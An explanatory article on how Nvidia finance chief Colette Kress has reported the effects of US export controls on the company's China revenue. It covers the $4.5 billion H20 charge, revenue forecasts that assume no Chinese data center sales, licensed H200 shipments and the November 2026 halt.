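# Colette Kress on US export controls and Nvidia's revenue from China

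## Who Colette Kress is and how Nvidia reports its China business

Colette Kress is the chief financial officer of Nvidia, the California company that leads the market for AI chips, and since November 2026 she has also been its interim chief executive. Each quarter she presents the company's results to investors. Since October 2022 she has had to account in those results for US export controls, which forbid the sale of advanced AI chips to certain countries without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and grants the licenses. Kress reports the financial effects on Nvidia, above all in China, which once supplied as much as a quarter of the company's data center revenue.

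Kress has a finance degree from the University of Arizona and an MBA from Southern Methodist University. According to Nvidia's 2013 announcement of her hiring, carried by TweakTown, she worked at Texas Instruments, then for 13 years at Microsoft and three at Cisco. She was finance chief of a large division at both Microsoft and Cisco. She joined Nvidia in September 2013. On 12 November 2026, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, had resigned and that Kress would do his job as well as her own until the board found a permanent successor.

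She held her first earnings call in both roles five days later. Hinchliffe (2026) noted in *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Kress spent most of her presentation acting as finance chief. On the call, Nvidia disclosed that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, as Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

### Where her statements appear

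Nvidia follows a fixed order on results day. For the quarter that ended in April 2026, Nvidia (2026) scheduled its results for about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time on 20 May, written commentary from Kress immediately afterwards, and a conference call at 2 p.m. The commentary is mostly tables and short explanations. For example, Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Results* opens with revenue of $57.0 billion beside the figures for the previous quarter and the year before.

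On the call, Kress reads prepared remarks, and then she and her colleagues take questions. Nvidia accepts questions only from financial analysts and institutional investors, though anyone can listen. Questioners tend to ask about whatever the prepared remarks left vague. In August 2025, after Kress had mentioned possible chip sales to China, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked what would have to happen for them to go ahead and what pace Nvidia could sustain, according to AllMind's machine transcript, *Q2 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*. Lawyers at a listed company ordinarily review the press release, commentary and prepared remarks beforehand, but they can't review a live answer, so its exact wording is a weaker basis for conclusions.

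Nvidia also sends the press release and the commentary to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It attaches them to a Form 8-K, a notice of current events that Kress signs, as it did in November 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). In its February 2026 8-K, Nvidia specified that the information does not become part of its other SEC filings (Nvidia, 2026). This keeps the information out of documents such as share prospectuses, for which companies face stricter liability.

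The quarterly report on Form 10-Q is the fullest account and the one with the most legal weight. It contains the financial statements, which are unaudited, along with notes and a long list of risks. US law requires a company's chief executive and its finance chief each to certify the report, and while Kress holds both posts, both certifications fall to her. The 10-Q can appear very quickly: Nvidia (2026) filed the one for the quarter to 26 July 2026 on 26 August, the day of the earnings call. (The annual equivalent is the 10-K.)

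Much of the caution in Kress's language comes from securities law. Before she speaks, Nvidia's head of investor relations warns listeners that the call may include forward-looking statements, that actual results "may differ materially", and that the company accepts no duty to update its statements unless the law requires it. He read this warning at the start of Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), and it was still in use in the *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The warning helps secure a legal protection called a safe harbor. If a company labels a forecast as a forecast and sets out the real risks beside it, shareholders generally cannot win a lawsuit merely because the forecast proved wrong. Statements about the past or present don't have this protection. Kress therefore has good reason to put conditions on anything she says about future sales in China, and to define past sales narrowly.

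### Fiscal years, guidance and gross margin

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), so most of it fell in calendar 2025. Its second quarter, for example, ended on 27 July 2025.

Guidance, which Nvidia calls its outlook, is the company's forecast of the next quarter's revenue and margins. In May 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $91.0 billion for the following quarter, plus or minus 2%, or roughly $89.2 billion to $92.8 billion. More than three weeks of that quarter had already passed, so the forecast partly covered business already in progress. Kress also states the assumptions behind the forecast, including whether it includes sales to China.

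Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods sold. In the quarter to July 2025 it was 72.4% on revenue of $46.7 billion, which left about $33.8 billion for research, other expenses and profit. The cost of goods includes stock that Nvidia can no longer sell, so a change in the export rules can lower the margin before it has much effect on revenue. Kress usually gives the margin both under standard US accounting rules (GAAP) and on a "non-GAAP" basis, which leaves out certain items, such as costs related to acquisitions. Until the start of fiscal 2027, the non-GAAP figure also left out employees' stock compensation. The two figures are often close. In the quarter to July 2025, the non-GAAP margin was 72.7%, compared with 72.4% under GAAP.

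### How the controls worked up to early 2025

BIS defines the chips it controls by their technical characteristics and groups them under classification numbers. The two most relevant here are 3A090.a, for chips, and 4A090.a, for computers and assemblies that contain them. Exporters need a license to send these products to China. If a manufacturer designs a chip that falls just outside the definition, it can sell that chip there without a license, at least until the government changes the definition.

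The US first announced controls on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Nvidia developed versions that complied. Lim (2024) reports in *Nvidia’s China sales are down to a ‘mid-single-digit percentage’* that these versions still offered the same advanced capabilities, and that the Biden administration tightened the rules in October 2023 to close the gap. Huang said Nvidia then "immediately paused" and "reset" its products for China. By February 2024, the company was shipping new alternatives that needed no license. Kress acknowledged at the time that the government had not granted Nvidia any license for the restricted products, so the license requirement effectively banned sales of the company's best chips to China.

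Lim cited press reports that Chinese technology companies were losing interest in Nvidia's redesigned chips, whose reduced performance was closer to that of cheaper Chinese chips. Chinese chipmakers were also presenting their products as the safer purchase, since Washington might impose new controls at any time. Nvidia therefore lost some sales in China that it could legally have made, which makes it harder to measure the effect of the controls from its revenue.

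Chinese demand recovered for a while. By early 2025 the Nvidia chip that Chinese companies wanted was the H20, a reduced version of the Hopper generation designed for the Chinese market, and interest rose further after the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek's success in January. That month the US government also published the much broader "AI Diffusion" rule, which would have required licenses worldwide for Nvidia's most popular data center products. In April the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license for China, and in May it announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion rule.

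### What Kress said about China before April 2025

On the call of 21 February 2024, Kress said China made up a "mid-single-digit percentage" of data center revenue and suggested that the share would be similar in the quarter then under way. Nvidia had earlier put the share at as much as 25%.

China's share of revenue can fall because sales elsewhere grow, even if sales to China hold steady. Nvidia's total revenue in the quarter Kress was reporting was up 265% on the year before, or 3.65 times as large. A country that had supplied a quarter of the earlier total and kept buying the same amount would make up about 7% of the later one. Huang did attribute a fall in China's data center revenue to the pause in products, so the controls had clearly reduced sales there, but Kress's percentage alone doesn't show by how much.

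A year later, on 26 February 2025, Huang, rather than Kress, compared sales in China with the past, saying they were half of what they had been before the controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Nvidia says America's trade war with China is hurting revenue*). This cannot be true of sales in dollars. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*, a compilation of company data, lists China revenue of $17.1 billion for fiscal 2025. Twice that is $34 billion, more than Nvidia's entire revenue of about $27 billion in the last full year before the controls. "Half" makes sense only as a share of revenue. Quiroz-Gutierrez gave China's share at the time as about 15% of total revenue, which is not directly comparable with the percentage Kress gave in 2024, because hers was a share of data center revenue.

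Kress was more guarded on the same call. Asked about President Trump's planned tariffs, she called them "an unknown" until the government decided when and where they would apply and how large they would be. She said she expected shipments to China to stay at about the same share of sales unless the regulations changed. Wall Street was not especially worried. Analysts at the brokerage Wedbush, led by Dan Ives, wrote the next day that with tariffs and export controls "the bark will be worse than the bite". The regulations changed within two months, when the government imposed the license requirement on the H20.

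### What counts as revenue from China

All these percentages depend on Nvidia identifying which sales are Chinese, which can be done in more than one way. A cloud company with headquarters in one country may order through a subsidiary in a second, have a manufacturer in a third build the servers, and run them in a fourth. Nvidia often sells to the manufacturer or to a distributor, so the company that uses the chips may not be its direct customer.

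Until mid-2025 Nvidia assigned revenue to the place where it billed the direct customer. From the third quarter of fiscal 2026 it has used the location of the customer's headquarters, which it believes gives a better picture of its geographic profile. (The Energy Mag, in *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), described the old method as one based on shipping destination, but Nvidia had stated in its filings that the shipping location could differ from the billing location.)

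The choice of method changes Nvidia's reported China revenue by billions of dollars. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to the annual report for fiscal 2026, puts revenue from China, based on customers' headquarters, at $12.3 billion in fiscal 2024, $25.0 billion in fiscal 2025 and $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Bullfincher's figure for fiscal 2025, based on billing location, is $17.1 billion. Chinese companies evidently placed substantial business through offices elsewhere, and comparing a figure from before the change in method with one from after it will show growth that never happened. Neither method shows where the chips were ultimately used.

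The China figure also depends on which products are counted. In the 10-Q for the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia reported $2.8 billion billed to China, including Hong Kong, about half the previous quarter's amount. On the earnings call, Kress said China had fallen to a low-single-digit percentage of data center revenue, which was $41.1 billion. Even 3% of that is only about $1.2 billion. If she was counting China the same way as the filing, more than half of the amount billed there came from other products, such as graphics cards for gaming.

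Singapore was the most conspicuous oddity under the old method. In that same quarter it accounted for $10.2 billion, or 22% of all revenue, far more than China and second only to the United States. A figure of that size for a small city-state raises an obvious suspicion, that Chinese buyers were using it to get around the controls. Kress addressed the figure in her prepared remarks on 27 August 2025. Customers, she said, "have centralized their invoicing in Singapore", and more than 99% of the data center compute revenue billed there was for customers based in the US. (Data center compute means AI processors and the systems built on them, without networking equipment.)

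The official transcript confirms that wording, but Nvidia made a narrower claim in the 10-Q. The 99% there applies only to "controlled" data center compute, which Nvidia defined as products that meet the characteristics of 3A090.a or 4A090.a. Kress left out this qualification, which excludes chips designed to stay outside those categories. Nvidia added in the filing that products billed to Singapore are "almost always shipped elsewhere", without naming the destinations. Kress's explanation accounts for most of the $10.2 billion and is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese companies were openly ordering large numbers of restricted chips through Singapore. But it is based on the nationality of the customer who placed the order, so it cannot rule out that some of the chips later reached China through resale.

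## The $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 chips

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages the next day. It warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The charges would fall in the quarter ending 27 April.

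According to Nvidia's 10-Q, the requirement also covers any other chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory), its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two. It applies to companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, wherever they take delivery. TrendForce noted that the government imposed a similar requirement on the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Huang told investors in May that Nvidia could not reduce Hopper any further, so this time it had no weaker version to offer.

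Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies that had ordered more H20s after DeepSeek's success, Nellis reported in April 2025. Many observers had expected the Trump administration to restrict the H20, which may also have led customers to order early, according to heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*.

When Kress presented the quarter's results on 28 May, the charge was $4.5 billion, down from the earlier figure of up to $5.5 billion. She said Nvidia had been able to reuse certain materials, so they no longer counted as a loss. Sternlicht (2025), in *Nvidia’s chips are among the world’s hottest commodities*, put the saving at about $1 billion, the difference between the two figures. Because $5.5 billion was an upper limit, the materials may have been worth less than that.

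### How a license requirement became a cost

Companies normally value inventory at what it cost them. If a company expects to recover less than that by selling it, US accounting rules require it to write down the inventory immediately and record the difference as an expense. The H20 lost nearly all its buyers on 9 April, and Nvidia couldn't count on getting a license to sell to them again, so it wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory.

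The other $2.6 billion was for goods that Nvidia did not yet own. Chips take months to make, so the company commits to buying from suppliers well before it sells the chips. It normally records the cost of these purchases when it sells the finished product. But once the parts have no profitable use, it has to book the expected loss immediately and record a liability. Kress said the commitments reflected the orders Nvidia had received from customers, including some for later in the year.

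More than half of the charge was for purchase commitments, so the actual chips must have accounted for much less than $4.5 billion. But the headline on Sternlicht's article described Nvidia as "likely trashing" $4.5 billion worth of chips, and Alan Amling, a supply chain professor at the University of Tennessee, predicted that they would end up in a landfill.

Lost sales are a different matter. They never appear in the accounts, because a company doesn't record revenue it failed to earn. Nvidia estimated them from the orders it had expected to fill, and nobody outside the company can check the estimate. Four figures from the May report are easy to confuse:

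| Figure | What it measures | Period | Place in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.6 billion | H20 sales made before the license requirement | Quarter to 27 April 2025 | Revenue |
| $2.5 billion | H20 sales that Nvidia could not ship | Quarter to 27 April 2025 | None (estimate) |
| $4.5 billion | Loss on H20 stock and purchase commitments | Quarter to 27 April 2025 | Cost of revenue |
| About $8 billion | H20 sales missing from the forecast | Quarter to 27 July 2025 | None (estimate) |

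Even specialists confused the charge with the lost revenue. Sternlicht wrote that Nvidia had "booked" a $2.5 billion loss in revenue, but the company had not recorded that amount as a loss.

Adding the charge to the lost sales is also a mistake, because it counts the cost of the chips twice. If a chip costs $30 to make and would sell for $100, Nvidia makes $70 by selling it and loses $30 by writing it off. The difference is $100, which equals the lost sale and already includes the $30 charge. For chips that Nvidia had not yet paid for or committed to make, the harm is smaller than the lost sale, because Nvidia avoids the cost of making them.

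The last three figures in the table add up to $15 billion, and a $15 billion figure was circulating at the time with conflicting meanings. On the call, Arya took it as the total effect on China sales, including the $8 billion. Fortune (2025) described it as sales Nvidia had already lost to earlier rounds of restrictions. When Arya asked how much was still to come, Kress neither adopted the number nor corrected it.

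The size of the lost sales is a little surprising. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the first 72 days of the quarter. At that pace, it would have sold about $1.2 billion more in the remaining 19 days, half of what Kress said it could not ship. Perhaps more deliveries were due late in the quarter. If customers were instead stocking up before an expected ban, some of the $8 billion would have been purchases made early, and Nvidia's lasting loss per quarter was smaller than the forecast implied.

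### The effect on gross margin

The charge was $4,538 million on revenue of $44,062 million, so it lowered gross margin by 10.3 percentage points. This matches Nvidia (2025), which reports a non-GAAP gross margin of 61.0%, or 71.3% without the charge. Nvidia included the charge in its main non-GAAP figure and gave the higher figure separately, which is more conservative than leaving the charge out altogether.

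Non-GAAP gross margin had been 73.5% in the previous quarter, so about 2.2 points of the decline had causes other than the H20. Nvidia pointed to the early production of more complex data center systems. The 10-Q also reports a net effect of 11.0 points from write-downs and purchase obligations across all products.

The charge reduced Nvidia's non-GAAP earnings from $0.96 to $0.81 a share. It also lowered the company's tax bill, so the cost after tax was about $3.7 billion. Nvidia still made a net profit of $18.8 billion.

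### Kress's argument on the May call

In her prepared remarks, Kress objected to the rule as well as reporting its cost. Her first complaint, in Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), was that the government had allowed no grace period for selling existing stock, although Nvidia had been selling the H20 for over a year with the previous administration's approval. The complaint is reasonable as a matter of fairness to a company that had followed the rules, but during a grace period Nvidia would have sold billions of dollars' worth of the chips to the customers the government wanted to keep them from.

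She also said that the H20 "does not have a market outside of China". Most outside experts agreed. Mobile World Live reported that Richard Windsor, founder of the industry blog Radio Free Mobile, thought Nvidia was unlikely to sell it elsewhere because its estimated computing throughput was only 14% of a high-end Nvidia chip's. Matthew Bryson, who covers Nvidia at Wedbush, told Sternlicht that the chips were going to China "because everyone would choose something better". Nvidia could have cut the price, but Bryson warned that this might take sales from its better products.

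The claim soon proved too strong. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to one customer outside China, whom Kress did not name. Nvidia (2025) reported in August that the sale let it release $180 million of the reserve it had created in April. When Nvidia sells stock whose cost it has already booked as a loss, it doesn't book the cost again, so its profit is higher. Kress put the benefit at 40 basis points, or 0.4 percentage points, of gross margin.

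Nvidia also seems to have sold the chips at a good price. If $180 million was their full cost, its gross margin on them was about 72%, close to its margin on everything else. The true margin was lower if Nvidia had written off only part of their cost or had to spend more to finish them. A margin near 72% does not fit the prediction that the H20 would sell abroad only at a steep discount.

Still, the release recovered only 4% of the charge, and $650 million from a single buyer is small compared with the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in the ten weeks before the rule. Kress would have been right to say that the H20 had no large market outside China.

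Her third argument was that losing access to China's market for AI accelerators, which she expected to grow to nearly $50 billion, would have a "material adverse impact" on Nvidia and benefit its foreign competitors "in China and worldwide". In reply to Arya, she called this a bigger issue than the write-down. The $50 billion is an estimate of what all suppliers together might sell, and Kress gave no date or method for it. It is twice the $25.0 billion that customers headquartered in China spent on all Nvidia products in fiscal 2025. Minutes later, Huang referred to "the $50 billion China market" as though it already existed.

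### How analysts read the charge

Nvidia's shares rose after the earnings report, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia shares rise on strong Q1 earnings, despite export control headwinds*. Fortune (2025) described the charge as slightly better than the $5.5 billion the company had warned of. Colello (2025), in *Nvidia Earnings*, raised the research firm Morningstar's estimate of the shares' value. Colello listed the write-off separately from the lost revenue and was encouraged that Nvidia was growing despite both. In effect, analysts treated the charge as a one-time cost that had little bearing on future profits.

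The charge was smaller than feared, but the lost sales were larger. Before the report, Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley had assumed Nvidia would lose about $1 billion of revenue in the April quarter and about $5 billion in the next, according to *Nvidia beats on Q1 revenue*. Kress put the losses at $2.5 billion and $8 billion. Moore had also warned that there was "simply no offset", because limited supply was already holding back Blackwell sales and giving up the H20 would not produce more Blackwell chips.

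On the call, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research told Kress that $8 billion was roughly $3 billion more than most people had expected. Since Nvidia was still forecasting revenue of $45 billion, he concluded that the rest of the business had to be doing $2 billion to $3 billion better than investors thought. Kress confirmed the $8 billion and credited growth in Blackwell and improving supply. Actual revenue for the quarter was $46.7 billion, with no H20 sales to customers in China.

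Analysts disagreed more about whether the chip would return to China. Thomas Martin, a portfolio manager at Globalt Investments, told Fortune it was "a reasonable question" whether the H20 had any market there under the Trump administration. Harsh Kumar of Piper Sandler thought Nvidia saw a way to sell it there again. Kumar was closer to right, because the government began reviewing H20 licenses again in late July, though officials wanted 15% of the revenue.

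Arash Azadegan, a supply chain professor at Rutgers, told Sternlicht that Nvidia and its investors would be "alright" but that the write-off might hurt manufacturers and component makers such as TSMC, Samsung and Micron.

### The security case and Nvidia's reply

The government said it imposed the rule because of the risk that Chinese buyers would use H20s in a supercomputer or divert them to one. This is why it based the requirement on bandwidth. The H20 is slow at calculation by Nvidia's standards, but a supercomputer joins thousands of chips, and its performance also depends on how quickly they can move data. Earlier limits had focused on the computing power of the individual chip, and still allowed sales of slower chips with high bandwidth.

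Supporters of restrictions pointed to alleged violations by Chinese companies. According to reports summarized by TrendForce, Tencent had installed H20s in a facility that it used to train a large AI model, possibly in violation of US rules. A group quoted by Fidelity thought that the supercomputer on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model was also likely to have breached US limits.

The wider aim, which Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) attributes to "China hawks" in Washington, was to preserve the US lead by denying Chinese AI labs computing power. Their concern continued after the H20. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published details of export approvals for the stronger H200 and a comparable AMD chip. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, according to Huamani and Rugaber's *Treasury secretary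 says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Defense Department has identified Tencent as having ties to the Chinese military. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied the next day that "the proper chip restrictions are in place".

Nvidia argues that export controls strengthen its Chinese rivals without stopping Chinese AI. On the May 2025 call, Huang argued at length that China would develop AI with or without American chips, so the choice was whether its developers would build on American technology. He estimated that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, and said that whichever platform they adopt will have an advantage everywhere else. Protecting Chinese chipmakers from US competition, he said, "only strengthens them abroad". In the 10-Q, Nvidia argues more narrowly that licensing makes it harder to support its customers and encourages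 them to look for other suppliers.

Some Chinese commentators agree. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites experts who said US pressure could accelerate the move to domestic chips. Nvidia and Chinese state media both want Washington to relax the controls, so neither is a neutral judge.

The H20 orders give each side some support. Chinese companies were apparently ready to spend $8 billion in one quarter on a chip that Bryson thought nobody else would choose, which suggests that Chinese alternatives were worse or in short supply. The rule therefore denied them computing power they could not easily replace. It also left billions of dollars a quarter for Chinese chipmakers to earn once they could make enough good chips. The case for the restriction is stronger if that took them a long time.

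## Revenue forecasts that leave out China

In May 2025 Kress told investors that about $8 billion of H20 sales were missing from her forecast for the next quarter. In every forecast since then she has assumed that Nvidia will sell no AI chips to customers in China, even when the US government was licensing such sales.

The table's China sales figures are for the quarter that had just ended, and the last column gives the revenue Nvidia later reported for the forecast quarter.

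| Call | China sales reported | Revenue forecast | China assumption | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2025 | No H20 sales | $54 billion | No H20 sales | $57.0 billion |
| 19 November 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | $65 billion | No data center compute revenue | $68.1 billion |
| 25 February 2026 | No H200 sales | $78 billion | No data center compute revenue | $81.6 billion |
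| 20 May 2026 | No H200 sales | $91 billion | No data center compute revenue | $96.2 billion |
| 26 August 2026 | H200s worth under 1% of data center revenue, or less than $0.9 billion | $108 billion | No data center compute revenue | $115.8 billion |
| 17 November 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products | Above Wall Street's targets | No licensed Hopper products | Quarter ends in January 2027 |

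Each dollar forecast is the midpoint of a range of plus or minus 2%. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) is the source for the description of the latest forecast. The $50 million in the second row is Nvidia's total for the H20, and Kress did not say how much of it came from China.

Nvidia's forecasts leave out only part of its revenue from China. In its written outlook for May 2026, the company said it was "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China". The forecast still includes sales of gaming cards, networking equipment and other products to Chinese customers, and these can be large. Customers headquartered in China spent $19.7 billion with Nvidia in fiscal 2026, and the H20 accounted for only about a quarter of that.

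### What an assumption of zero means

Nvidia's forecasts included no revenue from China because sales there depended on decisions by two governments, which it could not estimate the way it estimates orders from a cloud company. Kress was not predicting that China would buy nothing, and Nvidia treated any sales it did make there as additional to the forecast.

In August 2025 Kress left H20 sales to China out of Nvidia's $54 billion revenue forecast for the quarter, but said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of the chips if geopolitical issues eased. The issues did not ease, and in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) she reported that large orders "never materialized", blaming both geopolitics and growing competition in China. Nvidia's actual revenue was $57.0 billion, comfortably above the forecast. If she had included $3.5 billion of H20 sales, the middle of her range, the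 forecast would have been $57.5 billion and Nvidia would have fallen slightly short.

A year later, Kress forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, or $105.8 billion to $110.1 billion with the range that Fortune (2026) reported. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, $7.8 billion more than the midpoint. The $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China made up about 31% of that excess. Without them, revenue would have been $113.4 billion, still above the top of the range.

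Nvidia usually beats its forecasts anyway. In the four previous quarters, revenue was between 4.6% and 5.7% above the midpoint, with little or no help from China. This time it was 7.2% above, or 5.0% without the China sales. Nvidia's forecasts thus seem to have a margin of caution of around 5% that has nothing to do with China, and the Hopper sales account for the rest of the October surprise. (This assumes that Nvidia could not have used the same manufacturing capacity for other customers. If it could, the sales to China added less than $2.4 billion.)

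An assumption of zero can also be well below what Nvidia expects. When Kress gave the $108 billion forecast, a month of the quarter had passed and Nvidia had already begun shipping H200s to China, so she presumably knew something about the orders still to come. An investor who took the zero as her best estimate would have been wrong by $2.4 billion.

### Licenses from Washington, resistance from Beijing

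To sell an H200 in China, Nvidia needs the US government to license the export and the Chinese government to allow the import. Over the period in the table, the main obstacle shifted from the US government to the Chinese government.

In November 2025 Kress was still disappointed that Nvidia could not ship "more competitive data center compute products to China". After a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping that year, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers. In January 2026 the US eased its policy and began reviewing applications individually, subject to security conditions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. The US eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

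The licenses produced no revenue at first. In Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said the US had approved small amounts of H200s, but that the company did not know "whether any imports will be allowed into China". Her position was the same three months later, in Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Fortune (2026) explained that Beijing was trying to build up local suppliers and had resisted the American initiative. So for at least those three months, US export controls were not what kept the licensed chips out of China.

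Beijing relented slightly. Kress reported the first H200 shipments in August 2026, and Reuters reported that several major Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 of the chips over a few months. But around 600,000 more were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

Nvidia can't have counted most of those 600,000 chips as sold. It reported less than $3.3 billion in sales of H200s and other licensed Hopper chips to China over the two quarters. If that covered all 600,000 chips, each would have sold for under $5,500, a small fraction of the price of an H200. If Nvidia still owns the chips and cannot deliver them, it might have to consider another inventory charge. Its position would be better than it was with the H20, though, because it designed the H200 for customers everywhere.

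### The halt of November 2026

On 17 November 2026, after reporting the $2.4 billion of sales, Kress said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data center products to China. She gave no reason, AsiaOne noted, and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia was already routinely leaving China out of its revenue forecasts.

Some coverage went further than Kress did. CBS News ran the headline *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*, but she had described only the present and made no commitment to stay out of the market. Her wording also leaves open the possibility that the last shipment went out before Huang resigned on 12 November, in which case the events of that week could not have caused the halt.

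Chinese policy is the simplest explanation. With hundreds of thousands of chips waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more, and Kress had been warning investors about Chinese import approval since February. But sales had just reached their highest level since the H20 restriction, and Reuters described growing demand for computing power among Chinese companies, so Nvidia might have been expected to slow its shipments before ending them.

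New US export rules came out on 16 November, the day before the call. Technopolis News mentioned them alongside the halt, and the timing suggests a possible link. However, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, described the halt as Nvidia's own decision, made despite having permission to sell. If the rules had canceled the licenses, Kress could easily have said so, and had no obvious reason not to.

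The decision may instead have come from the board. On the day of the call, Nvidia announced a committee of directors to oversee national security policy, export compliance and trade risk. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, with Stephen Neal and John Dabiri as the other members. Nvidia's national security and trade compliance teams now report directly to the committee, and to Kress on daily operations. The announcement did not mention the halt, and the committee was probably too new to have ordered it. But the same directors could have wanted both the committee and the halt. Harvey Jones, the board's chair, said in the Bloomberg report that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

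*Nvidia adds board oversight of national security and export compliance* (Betz, 2026) described the committee as coming amid leadership turmoil and tighter US restrictions. Technopolis News attributed Huang's departure partly to an affair with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. According to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026), Jones told investors only that Huang had resigned after it emerged that his personal conduct did not meet Nvidia's standards. The board was still investigating.

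Ending licensed shipments would do little to stop smuggling, since smugglers work without licenses. It might still appeal to a board under scrutiny, because any licensed chip that later reached a prohibited user would be very hard to explain. The cost was also modest, because the $2.4 billion in revenue carried less profit than the same amount of Nvidia's average sales. Kress had told investors in August that Hopper shipments lowered the company's overall gross margin.

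Chinese policy is the best supported of these explanations, and it had been limiting sales for most of the year. It explains less well why Nvidia stopped altogether just after its best quarter for licensed sales. The scandal and the board's new interest in export controls fit that timing better, but there is little other evidence for them.

### How much the missing revenue matters to investors

Investors can treat China as a possible bonus or as a market that Nvidia no longer needs. Arya's question in August 2025 about what would have to happen for H20 sales to go ahead reflects the first view. Huang went much further in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported.

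Analysts have been enthusiastic about forecasts that exclude Chinese AI chip sales. Dan Ives, by then at Yorkville Ives, told Fortune in August 2026 that Nvidia had given "stunning guidance". After the November call, Kerravala called the results "a solid beat and raise" and concluded that Nvidia could carry on without its founder, at least in the short term. Neither comment was about China, but both analysts evidently thought Nvidia's prospects were excellent without those sales.

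On the call where Kress announced the halt in Hopper sales to China, Nvidia raised its revenue growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from about 70% to about 75%. If revenue in the final quarter of fiscal 2027 only matches the previous quarter's, the full year will come to about $409 billion, and the extra five percentage points of growth will be worth about $20 billion. That is about twice the $9.6 billion that a year of Hopper sales to China would bring in at the October quarter's pace.

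Nvidia has put the potential of an open Chinese market at $50 billion a year, which would be about 7% of the revenue it expects in fiscal 2028. To earn that much, Nvidia would need both governments to change course, and it would have to win the sales from Chinese competitors. In February 2026 Kress described these competitors as "making progress" with the help of money from recent stock market listings.

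### Do sales to China deprive American buyers?

Some US legislators object to the sales, arguing that if Nvidia cannot make enough chips for everyone, every chip it sells to China is one that an American company goes without. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced the GAIN AI Act in 2025 for this reason. It would have required chipmakers to serve US buyers before exporting advanced chips to China and certain other countries. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill that October, but Congress left it out of the final bill in December.

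Nvidia said in September 2025 that it could fill any new order for its older H100 and H200 chips without delay, even though cloud companies were renting out all the ones they had running. It also denied that selling the H20 reduced the supply of its other products.

Kress has since described strong demand for older chips. In November 2025 she said that customers were fully using their installed Hopper chips and even those from the previous generation, Ampere. By February 2026 these were largely "sold out in the cloud", and in May she said H100 rental prices had risen 20% since the start of the year. Nvidia's reply could still be true, because cloud companies can run out of old chips to rent while Nvidia still has new ones to sell.

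Limited electricity probably explains why American companies didn't buy more H200s despite the shortage of computing power. Kress said in February that "every data center is power constrained", and cited tests in which a Blackwell system achieved up to 50 times Hopper's performance per watt. A company with a limited power supply would much rather wait for Blackwell than fill its data center with H200s. A finished H200 that goes to China may therefore be little loss to American buyers.

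The legislators have a better case about the parts and factory capacity needed to make the chips. On the August 2026 call, Kress called Nvidia's forecast of 70% growth in fiscal 2028 "a supply-constrained outlook". She said customers' own plans pointed to a doubling, and she expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that year. She singled out memory, whose price had risen faster than Nvidia expected. The H200 uses the same type of high-bandwidth memory as Blackwell, so making H200s for China could leave less memory for chips that American companies do want. Nvidia's assurances from September 2025 are hard to apply to a shortage this severe.

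Nvidia earned lower margins on the Hopper chips it sold to China than on its other products, which is some evidence against a simple trade-off. If it could easily have turned the same materials into Blackwell chips, it would have made more money. Either the materials were not that interchangeable, or Nvidia thought a foothold in China was worth the lost profit.

In any case the amounts are small. The difference between 70% growth and a doubling is more than $120 billion in revenue. Even if Nvidia could have redirected all its Hopper sales to China at the October quarter's pace, it would have closed about 8% of that gap. The legislators' best example may be the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which used up scarce memory and were not doing any computing for either country.

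## The US government's share of chip sales to China

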